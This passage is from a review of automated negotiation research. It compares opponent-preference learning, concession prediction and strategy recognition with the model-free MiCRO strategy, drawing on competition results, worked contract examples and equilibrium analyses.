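This reply is best only against an opponent whose concession curve is fixed. A Hardliner never concedes, so a buyer gains nothing by waiting for it, and two agents that each wait for the other to concede may get nothing. The buyer also has to know the supplier's reservation value. If it is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the supplier never accepts the contract worth 0.9 to the buyer, and a buyer that keeps proposing that contract will miss the one worth 0.75.

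### Predicting the curve

An agent can try to predict an opponent's concessions by extending the trend in the offers it has received. It measures these offers in its own utility, so it doesn't need to know the opponent's preferences. *Using Gaussian Processes to Optimise Concession in Complex Negotiations against Unknown Opponents* (Williams, Robu and colleagues, 2011) describes an agent that uses this method to set its own rate of concession during a session. It predicts with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a range of plausible curves to the data and gives the uncertainty at each point. The agent outperformed the leading agents from the 2010 competition. Its predictions change how much it concedes, unlike the learning in the 2012 comparison, which affects the choice of offer.

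Florijn and colleagues tested a version of the same predictor on 8,500 negotiations. It keeps only the best offer received in each short time window, which reduces the noise from offers that suit the agent badly. It then predicts both sides' curves, draws many random samples from the predictions, and records where the sampled curves meet. The share of samples in which the curves never meet gives the probability of no deal.

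After ten rounds, the average error in the predicted utility was 0.13 when the deal was more than 70 rounds away and 0.05 when it was fewer than 20 rounds away. The error measure also accounts for how widely the prediction is spread. Guessing the midpoint between the two opening offers gave errors of 0.17 and 0.10, respectively.

These figures are of little use for judging predictions early in a session with a Boulware opponent. Florijn and colleagues left out sequences that contained only repeated offers, because such sequences have no trend to extend. In the example contract, a Boulware supplier repeats the same offer for the first 68% of the session, just as a Hardliner would. Prediction becomes easier once the supplier starts changing its offers, but the buyer then has less time to use the prediction.

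The two kinds of learning can also support each other. Florijn and colleagues ranked all 3,072 deals by how likely each was to be the final one. When they used only the predicted utility, the actual deal ranked in the top 15% in 63% of cases. Ruling out deals worth less than 0.5 to the opponent raised this to 77%. That step used accurate information about the opponent, so a learned model might help less.

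### Recognising the tactic

An agent can also try to identify the opponent's strategy from a list of known ones, instead of predicting the curve directly. Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker trained a neural network to do this in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies* (2021). Their list had ten strategies: Boulware, random offers and eight finalists from automated negotiation competitions. The network's inputs were the sequence of utilities on both sides, including estimates from Smith's frequency model, and the type of each move, such as a concession or a selfish step.

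When the opponent's preferences came from a known set, the network's average accuracy over four scenarios rose with the length of the session:

| Rounds completed, out of 100 | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| 20 | 39% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 60 | 62% |
| 80 | 67% |
| 100 | 92% |

Guessing at random would be right 10% of the time. The largest improvement comes in the last 20 rounds, which Li and colleagues attribute to most of these agents staying tough until near the end. The session is almost over by the time the network can reliably recognise a late conceder, so they suggest using the result in the next session with the same opponent.

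Recognition also depends on familiar conditions. When Li and colleagues tested the network on an opponent with preferences it hadn't seen in training, accuracy after 60 rounds ranged from 19% to 61%. When they changed the scenario instead, it ranged from 22% to 58%. Small scenarios were harder because, with only 18 possible deals, even an agent that concedes whenever it can will spend most of 100 rounds repeating earlier offers, and so look much like a stubborn one. These accuracies are averages over all ten strategies, so they don't show how well the network recognised Boulware.

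The agent in *ChargingBoul* already carries what it learns from one session into the next. After it recognises a Boulware opponent, it sets its own concession exponent to

β = 0.2 × 2^(5 − index)

where the index is higher the later the opponent began to vary its offers. An index of 5 gives β = 0.2, and an index of 7 gives β = 0.05. The agent thus tries to concede as late as its opponent does. This protects it from giving way first, but it is more cautious than the best reply to a fixed curve, which would be to wait for the opponent to come down before conceding at all. Matching is safer if the opponent is also adjusting to what it has seen.

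ChargingBoul came second for individual utility in the 2022 competition, averaging 0.724, just 0.001 behind the winner. It came first with 0.742 in an unofficial rerun, after the developers of another agent had fixed a bug. It also came first when the organisers switched off the agents' learning between sessions. Its basic tactic of conceding late was enough to win without recognising Boulware opponents, so recognising them can't be the main reason for its success.

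## What preference learning gains against tit-for-tat opponents

A Boulware supplier concedes according to time, so better offers from the buyer don't make it concede faster. A tit-for-tat supplier lowers its target whenever the buyer's offers improve for it, and a buyer that knows the supplier's preferences can make such offers while giving up little. This suggests that learning the opponent's preferences should help more against tit-for-tat than against Boulware.

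The large 2012 comparison by Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues can't show whether the argument is right, because none of its eight opponents was a plain tit-for-tat agent. Other experiments come closer to testing it, and so far they don't support it.

### A shop that learns which bundles to suggest

Somefun, Klos and La Poutré come closest to a direct test in *Online Learning of Aggregate Knowledge about Non-linear Preferences*. They simulated an online shop that sells ten goods and negotiates with each customer over the contents and price of a bundle. The customer opens with a bundle and a bid. If the bids rise too slowly, the shop is likely to suggest adding or removing one good. The aim is to find the bundle with the largest gains from trade, meaning the customer's valuation minus the shop's. Every customer's opening bundle differs from that one by three goods.

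The shop learns from how bids change when it switches bundles. Suppose a customer bids 40 for one bundle and 55 for the next. The shop records a difference of 15, assuming the customer understates both values by about the same amount. It averages such differences over many customers, so it learns what customers want in general rather than what this one wants.

Somefun and colleagues compared this shop with one that knew the distribution of preferences from the start and one that suggested neighbouring bundles at random. Each shop faced 12,000 customers in each of ten settings. Time-dependent customers began by bidding half their valuation and closed the gap by about 3% a round. Tit-for-tat customers conceded as much as the shop's latest offer had improved for them and never took a concession back. Talks also had a 2% chance of breaking down each time.

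| Customers | Shop's suggestions | Gains from trade, final bundle | Customers who agree | Rounds to a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-dependent | random | 778 | 76.4% | 13.7 |
| Time-dependent | learned | 863 | 86.0% | 8.2 |
| Time-dependent | known distribution | 940 | 86.2% | 8.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | random | 728 | 87.5% | 7.4 |
| Tit-for-tat | learned | 797 | 91.9% | 5.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | known distribution | 876 | 92.6% | 4.7 |

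Learning helped with both kinds of customer, but less with tit-for-tat customers on every measure. We can combine the two main columns by counting failed sessions as 0 and assuming that failed and successful sessions ended on equally good bundles. Learned suggestions then raised average gains from trade by about 25% with time-dependent customers and 15% with tit-for-tat customers. For the shop that already knew the distribution, the increases were 36% and 27%.

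Tit-for-tat customers did reciprocate, as argued. When the shop suggests a better bundle, such a customer concedes all of the added value plus whatever the shop took off its own margin. But according to Somefun and colleagues, this also leads the two sides to agree before the shop has found the best bundle.

Tit-for-tat customers may also have conceded to the random shop when it had made no real concession. After an unsuccessful suggestion, the shop returns to the customer's preferred bundle before trying another. A customer that compares each offer only with the previous one, and ignores offers that get worse, will treat that return as an improvement and concede again. This would narrow the gap between good and bad suggestions.

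The study is a limited test of the argument because its time-dependent customers conceded fastest at the start, unlike Boulware agents. Somefun and colleagues also report the gains from trade only as a total for both sides, not how the price divided them, so the shop's own profit from learning is unknown.

### An opponent that gives little to learn from

In *Unanimously Acceptable Agreements for Negotiation Teams in Unpredictable Domains*, Sanchez-Anguix, Aydogan and colleagues (2016) tested a team of four agents, such as friends booking a trip together, against one opponent at a time in negotiations of up to three minutes. The opponents included Nice Tit for Tat, which matches progress towards the estimated Nash solution, and a Boulware agent with β = 0.2.

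Members of the basic team had no preference models. Members of the Bayesian team modelled the preferences of both the opponent and their teammates, and began using these models after 70% of the negotiation time had passed. The table gives the team's score, which is the product of the four members' utilities, and the opponent's utility.

| Opponent | Members' preferences | Team, basic | Team, Bayesian | Opponent, basic | Opponent, Bayesian |
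|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice Tit for Tat | similar | 0.173 | 0.164 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Nice Tit for Tat | average | 0.141 | 0.158 | 0.691 | 0.669 |
| Nice Tit for Tat | dissimilar | 0.184 | 0.196 | 0.572 | 0.559 |
| Boulware | similar | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.696 | 0.695 |
| Boulware | average | 0.210 | 0.224 | 0.585 | 0.574 |
| Boulware | dissimilar | 0.254 | 0.271 | 0.505 | 0.489 |

When team members disagreed with each other, the Bayesian team did slightly better, by about the same amount against either opponent. If the four members had equal utilities, each would gain between 0.01 and 0.02. Modelling the opponent contributed less than that, since Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues credit the improvement to members learning about one another. The opponent's utility fell in every row, and significantly so against Nice Tit for Tat, so the Bayesian team did not find deals that were better for both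 sides.

Some deals were better for both sides. Against Agent K, which adjusts its demands to the offers it receives, the Bayesian team with dissimilar members raised its own score from 0.174 to 0.209 and its opponent's utility from 0.397 to 0.457.

The difference seems to come from how much each opponent revealed. On some issues, nobody could guess the other side's preferences in advance, and these issues allowed 4,200 combinations of values. Near the end of a session, Nice Tit for Tat had sent about five of them. The Boulware agent sent mostly its favourite values, and the Bayesian model misjudged the rest. The argument for learning against tit-for-tat assumes that the buyer knows what the supplier wants when it starts to choose its offers, but these teams still didn't know after two minutes.

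In a further experiment, the Bayesian team chose values for those issues with either 75% of the weight on the opponent's estimated preferences and 25% on the team's, or the reverse.

| Who cares more about these issues | Nice Tit for Tat, favour opponent | Nice Tit for Tat, favour team | Boulware, favour opponent | Boulware, favour team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 0.126 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.206 |
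| Team | 0.154 | 0.196 | 0.189 | 0.213 |
| Opponent | 0.192 | 0.259 | 0.300 | 0.340 |

Favouring the team raised its score by 27% to 49% against Nice Tit for Tat, but by only 10% to 13% against Boulware. Trying to please the opponent therefore lowered the team's score more against the reciprocating agent, contrary to the argument. All of these sessions ended in a deal, so the team's selfishness didn't cause any negotiations to fail.

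Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues give two reasons why learning preferences gained the team little against these opponents. The team had estimated both opponents' preferences badly, so the offers it designed to please them often didn't. Both opponents also accept a demanding offer when the deadline is near. Nice Tit for Tat settled on average after 162 to 177 of the 180 seconds, when it waits for the best offer it can still expect and accepts it. A team can therefore do better against it by demanding more. Raising each member's minimum utility from 0.5 to 0.65 increased the score of a Bayesian team with average similarity from 0.158 to 0.268 against Nice Tit for Tat. That increase is more than six times what the same team had gained from its models.

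Nice Tit for Tat is a complicated agent, though, and a plain tit-for-tat agent might have replied to each better offer long before the deadline.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that the supplier measures the buyer's offers by its own utility, answers each gain with an equal concession, and has no model of the buyer. Under these assumptions, knowing the supplier's preferences can be very valuable, but only to the buyer.

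In the example contract, suppose the supplier starts with a target of 1 and accepts any offer that meets its target. The buyer opens with its ideal contract, which is worth 0 to the supplier, and then proposes low price, fast delivery and short warranty. The supplier gains 0.5, so it lowers its target to 0.5 and accepts, which leaves the buyer with 0.9. A buyer that didn't know the supplier's preferences and proposed the middle value on every issue would also get an immediate agreement, because that contract is worth 0.5 to the supplier too. But this buyer would get only 0.5, which is 0.4 less than the informed buyer, while the supplier's payoff would be the same.

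(A buyer can sometimes get there without a model. If it gives up what it cares about least, it shortens the warranty first and reaches the same contract. It is lucky that the supplier cares most about the warranty.)

Baarslag and colleagues designed Nice Tit for Tat to avoid settling for so little. Suppose the supplier matches the buyer's progress towards the Nash solution, where the supplier would get 0.65. The offer worth 0.5 is 77% of the way there, so the supplier lowers its target only to 0.73 and refuses the offer. The buyer has to give up some delivery speed as well, and they settle at the Nash solution, with 0.75 for the buyer and 0.65 for the supplier. For each 0.1 it gains, the supplier now concedes about 0.054 instead of 0.1.

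Some reciprocating agents ignore the size of a concession. *Deniz* (Jonker and Aydoğan, 2021) describes an agent meant to advise human negotiators. Deniz uses estimates of both sides' utilities to sort the opponent's recent moves into types, such as concessions and selfish moves, and decides from the pattern whether to concede. How far it concedes depends on a time-based schedule, so an offer that improves its position by 0.35 leads to no larger target cut than one that improves it by 0.05. MiCRO also ignores the value of the offers it receives and counts only how many different ones there are. Against either agent, a better-chosen offer is still more likely to be acceptable, but the buyer gets no extra concession for it.

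If the buyer switches its offer from low price, slow delivery and long warranty to low price, medium delivery and short warranty, both sides gain. A supplier that matches its own gains rewards this switch with a concession. A supplier that matches the buyer's sacrifices, which requires a model of the buyer, would treat it as a small retreat, because the buyer's utility rises by 0.05 and the plain formula would raise the supplier's target by that amount. The buyer could then no longer earn concessions by finding offers that sacrifice none of its own utility.

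The argument also breaks down if the supplier copies concessions on each issue separately. A well-informed buyer starts with the best concession available, moving from a long warranty to a medium one. The buyer loses 0.05 and the supplier gains 0.25. The supplier then copies the move by going from short to medium, which is the least useful concession for the buyer. The supplier gives up 0.25, but the buyer gains only 0.05.

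In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a neural network repeatedly practiced negotiating over three issues against a relative tit-for-tat agent. The network learned to give up one issue and hold out for the other two. Its opponent responded by conceding on the issue it valued most, and the opponent's offers moved away from the Pareto frontier. The network did well from this, unlike its opponent.

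Against a tit-for-tat agent with a Bayesian preference model, the same kind of network learned to settle near the Nash solution within four moves. The opponent's preference model seems to have turned a lopsided result into a balanced one, though the study used only one ordering of preferences. A discount factor also pushed this second pair to settle quickly. The network had over a thousand rounds of training to find its strategy, which a buyer meeting a new supplier doesn't have.

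### When both sides reciprocate and learn

In the example contract, giving the supplier a model of the buyer's preferences mainly changes how the two split the utility. Their utilities total 1.4 whether the buyer exploits a naive supplier (0.9 for the buyer and 0.5 for the supplier) or meets one that knows where the Nash solution is (0.75 and 0.65). The supplier needs a fairly good model to protect itself. If it wrongly assumes the buyer's weights are the same as its own, it accepts the contract worth 0.9 to the buyer.

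The larger benefit could be reaching a deal at all, since two tit-for-tat agents that concede on the wrong issues tend to stall. If learning had prevented every failure between Lee and Chang's absolute tit-for-tat agents and left their completed deals unchanged, each side would have gained about 0.26. This is an upper bound on the gain from avoiding failures. None of the experiments described here tested such a pair both with and without a learned model.

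Getting close to the ceiling would be difficult, because each agent needs to know about the other's preferences before the other has revealed much. It doesn't need to know a lot, though. Hindriks and Tykhonov note that an agent can propose a trade-off once it knows of one issue that matters more to itself than to the opponent, and one that matters more to the opponent. But two tit-for-tat agents won't learn even this if they both keep repeating their opening offers.

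Sanchez-Anguix, Tunalı and colleagues (2021), in *Can Social Agents Efficiently Perform in Automated Negotiation?*, built an agent that combines a frequency model with a tit-for-tat rule that compares blocks of offers instead of single ones. Early on, the agent explores the possible deals and accepts nothing. Once it has received enough different offers to rely on its model, it proposes the estimated Nash solution. If the opponent keeps repeating itself, the agent makes offers similar to the opponent's, and just before the deadline it sends back the best offer it has received. It did well on closeness to the Nash solution, and in some populations of agents no trader could gain by switching away from it. These results are for the whole agent, so they don't show how much its preference model contributed.

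The earlier team experiments, in which two teams of four also negotiated with each other, provide evidence that learning can help both sides. When neither team had Bayesian members, half of the 160 sessions failed. Both teams' average scores rose when one team included Bayesian members, and rose again when both did. Preventing failures evidently mattered more here than improving deals. However, these agents conceded according to elapsed time, and they were again learning about their teammates as well as their opponents.

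Jonker and Aydoğan tested a rare case in which two reciprocating agents each know the other's preferences. They gave two copies of Deniz the true utility functions and had them negotiate a job contract with 540 possible versions. The copies agreed after ten rounds on a deal worth 0.68 to the employer and 0.58 to the employee. The Nash solution would have given the employer 0.58 and the employee 0.70. The two contracts differed only in salary, and the product of the utilities in the agreed deal was within 3% of the maximum. This was a single session, and there was no run without the preferences for comparison. Even with accurate knowledge of the opponent's preferences, Deniz reached no deal with a hard-headed agent.

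Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov's 2009 mirroring agent uses its model of the opponent to resist exploitation. In the service-contract scenario, it did slightly better than an agent that used the same kind of model only to choose offers. Because both agents had a model, the comparison measures the benefit of adding reciprocation, not the benefit of having a model against an opponent that reciprocates.

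A test of Deniz gives some evidence of how well an agent can resist an informed opponent. Its designers tried to exploit it while looking at a display of the possible deals and the Pareto frontier, and the best utility they could get was about 0.7.

Newer agents also combine learning with reciprocity. *GENEGO*, an agent built on a language model, estimates its partner's priorities from the conversation and uses a tit-for-tat rule to avoid conceding too much. *BDI-based Opponent Modeling and Strategy Generation for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a preference model with a strategy that responds to the opponent, and tests the combination in 45 domains against 12 opponents. But an agent that reciprocates doesn't automatically use what it knows. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) required language models to name what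 they wanted in return for each concession. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

The 2012 experiment measured the gain from perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences against a Boulware opponent, but there is no comparable figure for tit-for-tat. The bundle study tests a shop that has learned from thousands of customers, and the team study combines the effects of knowing the opponent and knowing teammates. Getting a comparable figure would require repeating the 2012 experiment with a plain tit-for-tat opponent and reporting both sides' utilities.

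## Whether agents that learn nothing do as well

The experiments described so far measure how adding a preference model changes an agent's performance. Another test is to run an agent without a model against the best agents that have one. De Jonge (2022) did this in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* with MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers), the strategy from the market simulations. MiCRO has no opponent model and no settings to tune, yet it beat or tied with the leading entrants from four years of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition.

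### How MiCRO works

Before the session starts, a MiCRO agent sorts all possible deals from best to worst for itself. On each turn it then does the following:

1. It counts the different offers it has received and the different offers it has sent.
2. If it has sent no more than it has received, it sends the next deal on its list.
3. If it has sent more, it repeats one of its earlier offers, picked at random.

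The agent also repeats an earlier offer if the next deal is worth less than its reservation value. It accepts any offer at least as good as the worst one it would currently send. It needs only a ranking of the deals, so it would work for a user who can't put numbers on them.

Like tit-for-tat, MiCRO moves only when the opponent moves, but it ignores the size of the move. The supplier's offer of medium price, medium delivery and short warranty led a tit-for-tat buyer to cut its target to 0.55, but it would move a MiCRO buyer just one place down its list, to a contract worth 0.95. The MiCRO buyer would also move down one place if the supplier's new offer were worse for the buyer than the last one, because the buyer's gain doesn't show what the supplier gave up.

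Counting offers also prevents the standstill that ended many of Lee and Chang's tit-for-tat sessions. An agent that has sent as many different offers as it has received always sends a new one, so two MiCRO agents keep conceding until they agree or reach their reservation values.

In the example contract, with the buyer going first, two MiCRO agents negotiate like this:

| Round | Buyer's offer | Buyer | Supplier | Supplier's offer | Buyer | Supplier |
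|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low, fast, long | 1 | 0 | high, slow, short | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | low, fast, medium | 0.95 | 0.25 | medium, slow, short | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | low, fast, short | 0.9 | 0.5 | high, medium, short | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 4 | low, medium, long | 0.85 | 0.15 | low, slow, short | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | low, medium, medium | 0.8 | 0.4 | medium, medium, short | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 6 | low, medium, short | 0.75 | 0.65 | high, slow, medium | 0.05 | 0.75 |
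| 7 | low, slow, long | 0.7 | 0.3 | high, fast, short | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 8 | medium, fast, long | 0.7 | 0.1 | low, medium, short | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The buyer accepts the supplier's eighth offer, which is the Nash bargaining solution. The buyer had proposed the same contract in round 6, but the supplier was still demanding 0.75. (The supplier has two contracts worth 0.65. If it sends the other one first, they reach the same deal a round later.) Neither agent had any information about the other's weights.

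### Results against competition winners

De Jonge ran MiCRO against the top agents from each of four competitions, with three minutes per session. The table gives average utilities, first with and then without the sessions in which an agent met a copy of itself.

| Opponents | Scenarios | MiCRO, with copies | Best rival, with copies | MiCRO, without copies | Best rival, without copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
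| Top four of 2012 | 9 | 0.689 | 0.66 | 0.663 | 0.66 |
| Top three of 2013 | 18 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Top three of 2018 | 18 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| Top three of 2019 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The 2019 result is a tie, as is the 2012 result without copies. The 2018 and 2019 agents were also tested outside the conditions they were designed for, which were three-party talks and partly unknown preferences. The 2012 and 2013 agents did not have this disadvantage. CUHKAgent, whose value-counting model did well in Chang and Fujita's accuracy tests, averaged 0.508 against MiCRO, while MiCRO averaged 0.611 against it.

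MiCRO also beat both Boulware agents that come with the Genius platform, although de Jonge gives no scores for this test. In Brue and colleagues' markets, which also contained Hardliners, Boulware did better than MiCRO.

An average over a fixed group of opponents gives weak agents as much influence as strong ones, even though few people would keep using a weak agent. De Jonge therefore also treated the choice of agent as a game. Two players each pick an agent to negotiate for them, and the payoffs are the average scores for that pairing. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching to another agent. (Nash's name is on both ideas, but this one concerns stable choices and the Nash bargaining solution concerns a good deal.)

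In the experiment with the 2018 agents, a player whose opponent picks MiCRO gets 0.745 by also picking MiCRO, 0.686 with the next best agent, Beta One, and less with the others. Both players picking MiCRO is therefore an equilibrium. Both picking Beta One is also an equilibrium, but it gives each player only 0.708. In the other three experiments, both players picking MiCRO was the only equilibrium in which each player picks a single agent.

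Much of this strength comes from how well MiCRO does against itself, averaging 0.745 compared with 0.641 against the three 2018 agents.

MiCRO concedes one deal at a time, but it makes offers quickly because it has no calculations to slow it down. In the largest scenario, with 390,625 deals, two MiCRO agents always agreed within 80 seconds. A limit on rounds would be a bigger problem than a time limit. With 100 offers and the 3,072 party plans that Florijn and colleagues used, MiCRO would get through only the top 3% of its list.

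### Balance values

Two MiCRO agents go down their lists at the same pace, so their deal depends on where the parts they have covered first overlap. De Jonge calls the utilities at that point the balance values. In the example, the Nash solution is the only contract that is both among the buyer's eight best and among those worth at least 0.65 to the supplier, so the balance values are 0.75 for the buyer and 0.65 for the supplier.

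De Jonge shows that even when only one side uses MiCRO, that agent never makes a deal below its balance value with a consistent opponent. A consistent opponent doesn't reject an offer and then propose something no better for itself, unless it has first proposed the rejected offer itself. It also doesn't reject an offer that is at least as good for it as one it has already made.

An opponent that violates this assumption can exploit MiCRO, even in the example contract. All nine contracts with a high price are worth 0.4 or less to the buyer. The supplier can offer these nine, including some that are nearly as bad for itself, and then offer medium price, slow delivery and short warranty. The buyer refuses all ten but counts each as a concession, so by then it has lowered its demand to 0.6 and will agree to low price, slow delivery and short warranty. This gives the supplier 0.8 instead of 0.65,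 and the supplier only had to know that the buyer dislikes high prices. De Jonge considers it reasonable to assume that most agents are consistent most of the time, but doesn't claim that they always are.

A guaranteed balance value is useful only if it is good. De Jonge compared the balance values with the Nash bargaining solution in the 35 scenarios from the 2012 and 2013 competitions, with reservation values set to 0. Both sides' values were within 0.1 of the Nash solution in 29 scenarios, and within 0.05 in 20. De Jonge sees no obvious reason why this happens so often, but proves that it must happen under one condition. If the number of deals at least as good as the Nash solution is the same for both sides, the agents reach that solution at the same place on their lists. The example contract comes close to meeting this condition, with six contracts at least as good for the buyer and nine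 for the supplier.

### A lopsided contract

MiCRO does worse when one side has many more good deals than the other. Suppose the supplier cares almost entirely about the warranty, with weights of 0.05 for price, 0.05 for delivery and 0.9 for warranty. The buyer's weights stay the same. The Nash solution is now low price, fast delivery and short warranty, worth 0.9 to each side.

Two MiCRO agents miss this contract. The supplier has nine contracts with a short warranty, all worth at least 0.9 to it, and this is the last of them. By the time the supplier has gone through six, the buyer has conceded on delivery.

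The problem gets worse if the list contains more ways of charging a high price, for example in three different currencies that both sides consider equivalent. The extra contracts rank near the top for the supplier and near the bottom for the buyer, so the supplier can make more new offers without giving anything up.

| Version of the contract | Nash solution (buyer, supplier) | MiCRO's deal (buyer, supplier) | Contracts at least as good as the Nash solution (buyer, supplier) |
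|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.65 | 6, 9 |
| Supplier cares mostly about warranty | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.75, 0.925 | 3, 9 |
| Same, with three currencies for a high price | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.95 | 3, 15 |

In the last version, the buyer loses 0.3 and the supplier gains only 0.05.

A preference model would be valuable here. A buyer that knew how much the supplier cared about the warranty could keep sending new contracts with a medium or long warranty, certain that the supplier would refuse them. Each one would move the MiCRO supplier another place down its list. Once the supplier's demand had fallen to 0.9, the buyer could propose the Nash solution and get 0.9 for itself, an improvement of 0.15 or 0.3 depending on the version. Perfect knowledge gained far less than this against the Boulware agent in the 2012 experiment. (The buyer would be breaking the consistency rule, since it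 would turn down contracts better than some it had offered.)

Reservation values can also make MiCRO's deal differ from the Nash solution. If the buyer in the original contract has a rival quote worth 0.4, the Nash solution moves to 0.9 for the buyer and 0.5 for the seller. Two MiCRO agents still settle at 0.75 and 0.65, because neither concedes far enough to get near its reservation value.

### What de Jonge concludes

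De Jonge attributes MiCRO's success to the test scenarios and still considers opponent modelling an essential part of negotiation. De Jonge argues that success in these scenarios can't show that an opponent model is useful, because an agent can do equally well without one. De Jonge recommends testing new agents on harder problems, such as the very large non-linear scenarios of the 2014 competition or the board game Diplomacy, or at least comparing them with MiCRO. MiCRO is meant as a benchmark, not for practical use or for negotiating with people.

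The 2012 comparison of agents with no model and agents with perfect knowledge used the same general kind of scenario, so the small gains it found may partly reflect easy tests. But de Jonge's experiments don't measure what a model would add to any of the agents, because they compare whole agents that differ in many ways.

Negotiations among three parties were no harder for MiCRO. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, extended the strategy so that an agent makes a new offer only if every opponent has made at least as many new offers as it has. If it matched the most active opponent instead, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a third refused to concede and benefited. But the new rule could cause a deadlock, with one agent repeatedly accepting an old offer that another kept refusing. They solved this by counting the acceptance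 of a new offer as a concession.

MiCRO faced the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018 in ten scenarios from the 2015 competition. MiCRO scored 0.814 on average, the 2018 winner 0.805, the 2017 winner (PonPoko) 0.796 and the 2015 winner 0.758. MiCRO's lead over the 2018 winner may be due to chance. Three MiCRO agents formed an equilibrium in which each scored 0.837, and three PonPoko agents formed another in which each scored 0.746. However, for a player facing one MiCRO agent and one PonPoko agent, MiCRO was the worst of the four options, scoring 0.631.

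### Learning from one session to the next

*Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) reports a larger test, which analysed 427,500 sessions between the 19 agents from the 2022 competition. Each pair met 50 times in a row, with a new randomly generated scenario each time, and the agents knew who they were facing. The scenarios had roughly 200 to 10,000 possible deals. Each session lasted up to 60 seconds, and both agents scored 0 if they didn't reach a deal.

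In this analysis, an agent counts as learning if it saves information from earlier sessions and uses it to change its behaviour in later ones, as eleven agents did. Estimating an opponent's preferences during a session doesn't count, so the agents without learning could still have preference models, as many competition agents do. MiCRO, which de Jonge entered, had no preference model and didn't learn between sessions.

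The four agents with the highest average utility were all learners, led by the agent in *ChargingBoul* with 0.739. MiCRO came tenth with 0.640. The 11 learners averaged 0.666 and the other eight agents averaged 0.623, but the agent in last place was also a learner.

Renting then reran the tournament, erasing the agents' saved files after every session. ChargingBoul still came first. DreamTeam109Agent, which had ranked third with learning, fell to 17th, while SmartAgent rose from last to eighth. The fall shows how much DreamTeam109Agent relied on its memory, but its designers might have built a better single-session agent if they had known it would have none. In a longer tournament of 1,000 rounds, the scores became fairly stable after about 400 rounds, although some ranks kept changing.

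These results suggest that remembering an opponent's tactics can help even when the issues change each time. They don't measure the value of a preference model, because Renting left any such models on in both tournaments.

### Why MiCRO came tenth and still formed an equilibrium

MiCRO averaged higher utility per deal than ChargingBoul, the leader in the 2022 competition. Dividing each agent's average utility by its share of sessions with a deal gives about 0.90 for MiCRO and 0.83 for ChargingBoul. But MiCRO reached a deal in only 71% of its sessions, compared with 89% for ChargingBoul.

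Most of the difference came from a few opponents:

| Opponent | MiCRO's average | ChargingBoul's average |
|---|---|---|
| ProcrastinAgent | 0.104 | 0.490 |
| SmartAgent | 0.206 | 0.427 |
| BIUagent | 0.336 | 0.622 |
| Tjaronchery10Agent | 0.383 | 0.560 |

These four account for about 60% of the gap between the two agents. Tjaronchery10Agent starts out as a Hardliner against each new opponent, so an agent that repeats its offers whenever its opponent does will make no progress toward a deal with it. The other three may cause the same problem. When entering the agent, De Jonge (2022) described a different weakness in *MiCRO Agent 2022*, that it can't exploit weaker opponents. The scores suggest that failing to reach a deal with stubborn opponents hurt its performance more.

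The ranking changes when players can choose their agents. Renting calculated the average score for every pairing, including each agent against a copy of itself, from 2,500 sessions per pairing. Two agents were the best reply to themselves: MiCRO, with 0.820 for each player, and SuperAgent, a learner, with 0.767. Equilibria in which players choose at random between agents gave lower scores than either of these two pairings. ChargingBoul was not the best reply to itself, because it scored 0.809 against a copy while MiCRO scored 0.822 against it.

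This is consistent with MiCRO's low position in the tournament, where no agent met a copy of itself, so MiCRO's score left out the pairing that makes it stable. Equilibrium scoring is also unrealistic, because it assumes that players know all the payoffs and choose perfectly. Its results depend on which agents are available, and an agent that nobody entered might be a better reply to MiCRO.

MiCRO's result in the random scenarios also complicates de Jonge's explanation of its earlier success. Renting measured a scenario's balance by how far the total utility of two MiCRO agents fell short of the highest total any deal could give. About a third of the scenarios had no shortfall. All the agents did better in balanced scenarios, but their ranking hardly changed between balanced and unbalanced ones, so balance doesn't seem to have favoured MiCRO in particular.

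### How the other entrants change the ranking

Renting also recalculated the results for all 524,268 possible groups of two or more agents. Every agent came first in some groups. ChargingBoul came first in about a third, and MiCRO in fewer than 1%. As in the markets of Brue and colleagues, stubborn agents do well against agents that give in and badly against each other. Renting tried several other ranking methods and concluded that none was reliable for all purposes.

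The kind of market can matter as much as the group. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) ran nine types of agent in a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers bargained over price, and a matching procedure then paired them up. When supply and demand were balanced, agents that estimated the other side's price limit or learned their offers from examples did best among the carriers, and the simplest rule-based agents came near the bottom. Among the shippers, though, two of the leading designs ranked seventh and eighth out of nine.

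One carrier agent that had trained only in separate one-to-one negotiations found a match 62% of the time in the balanced market, but only 16% of the time when shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues argue that their results don't contradict de Jonge's, because the two sets of tests are difficult in different ways. Their agents bargained only over price, so there were no trade-offs between issues to model, and the results concern predicting a limit and competing for partners.

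### A checklist for testing a preference model

A test that avoids the problems described above would include the following:

- Keep the concession and acceptance rules fixed and change only the model. Include one version with no model and one with the opponent's true utility function.
- Erase saved data between sessions, so that the test doesn't mix preference learning with memory of earlier opponents. Test memory separately.
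- Use scenarios of different sizes, with different amounts of conflict and different shares of wasteful deals. Calculate the balance values and include lopsided scenarios where they are far from the Nash solution. Add some with non-linear utility functions.
- Run both short and long sessions. Use a limit on rounds as well as a real-time deadline, to separate the quality of the estimates from the cost of computing them.
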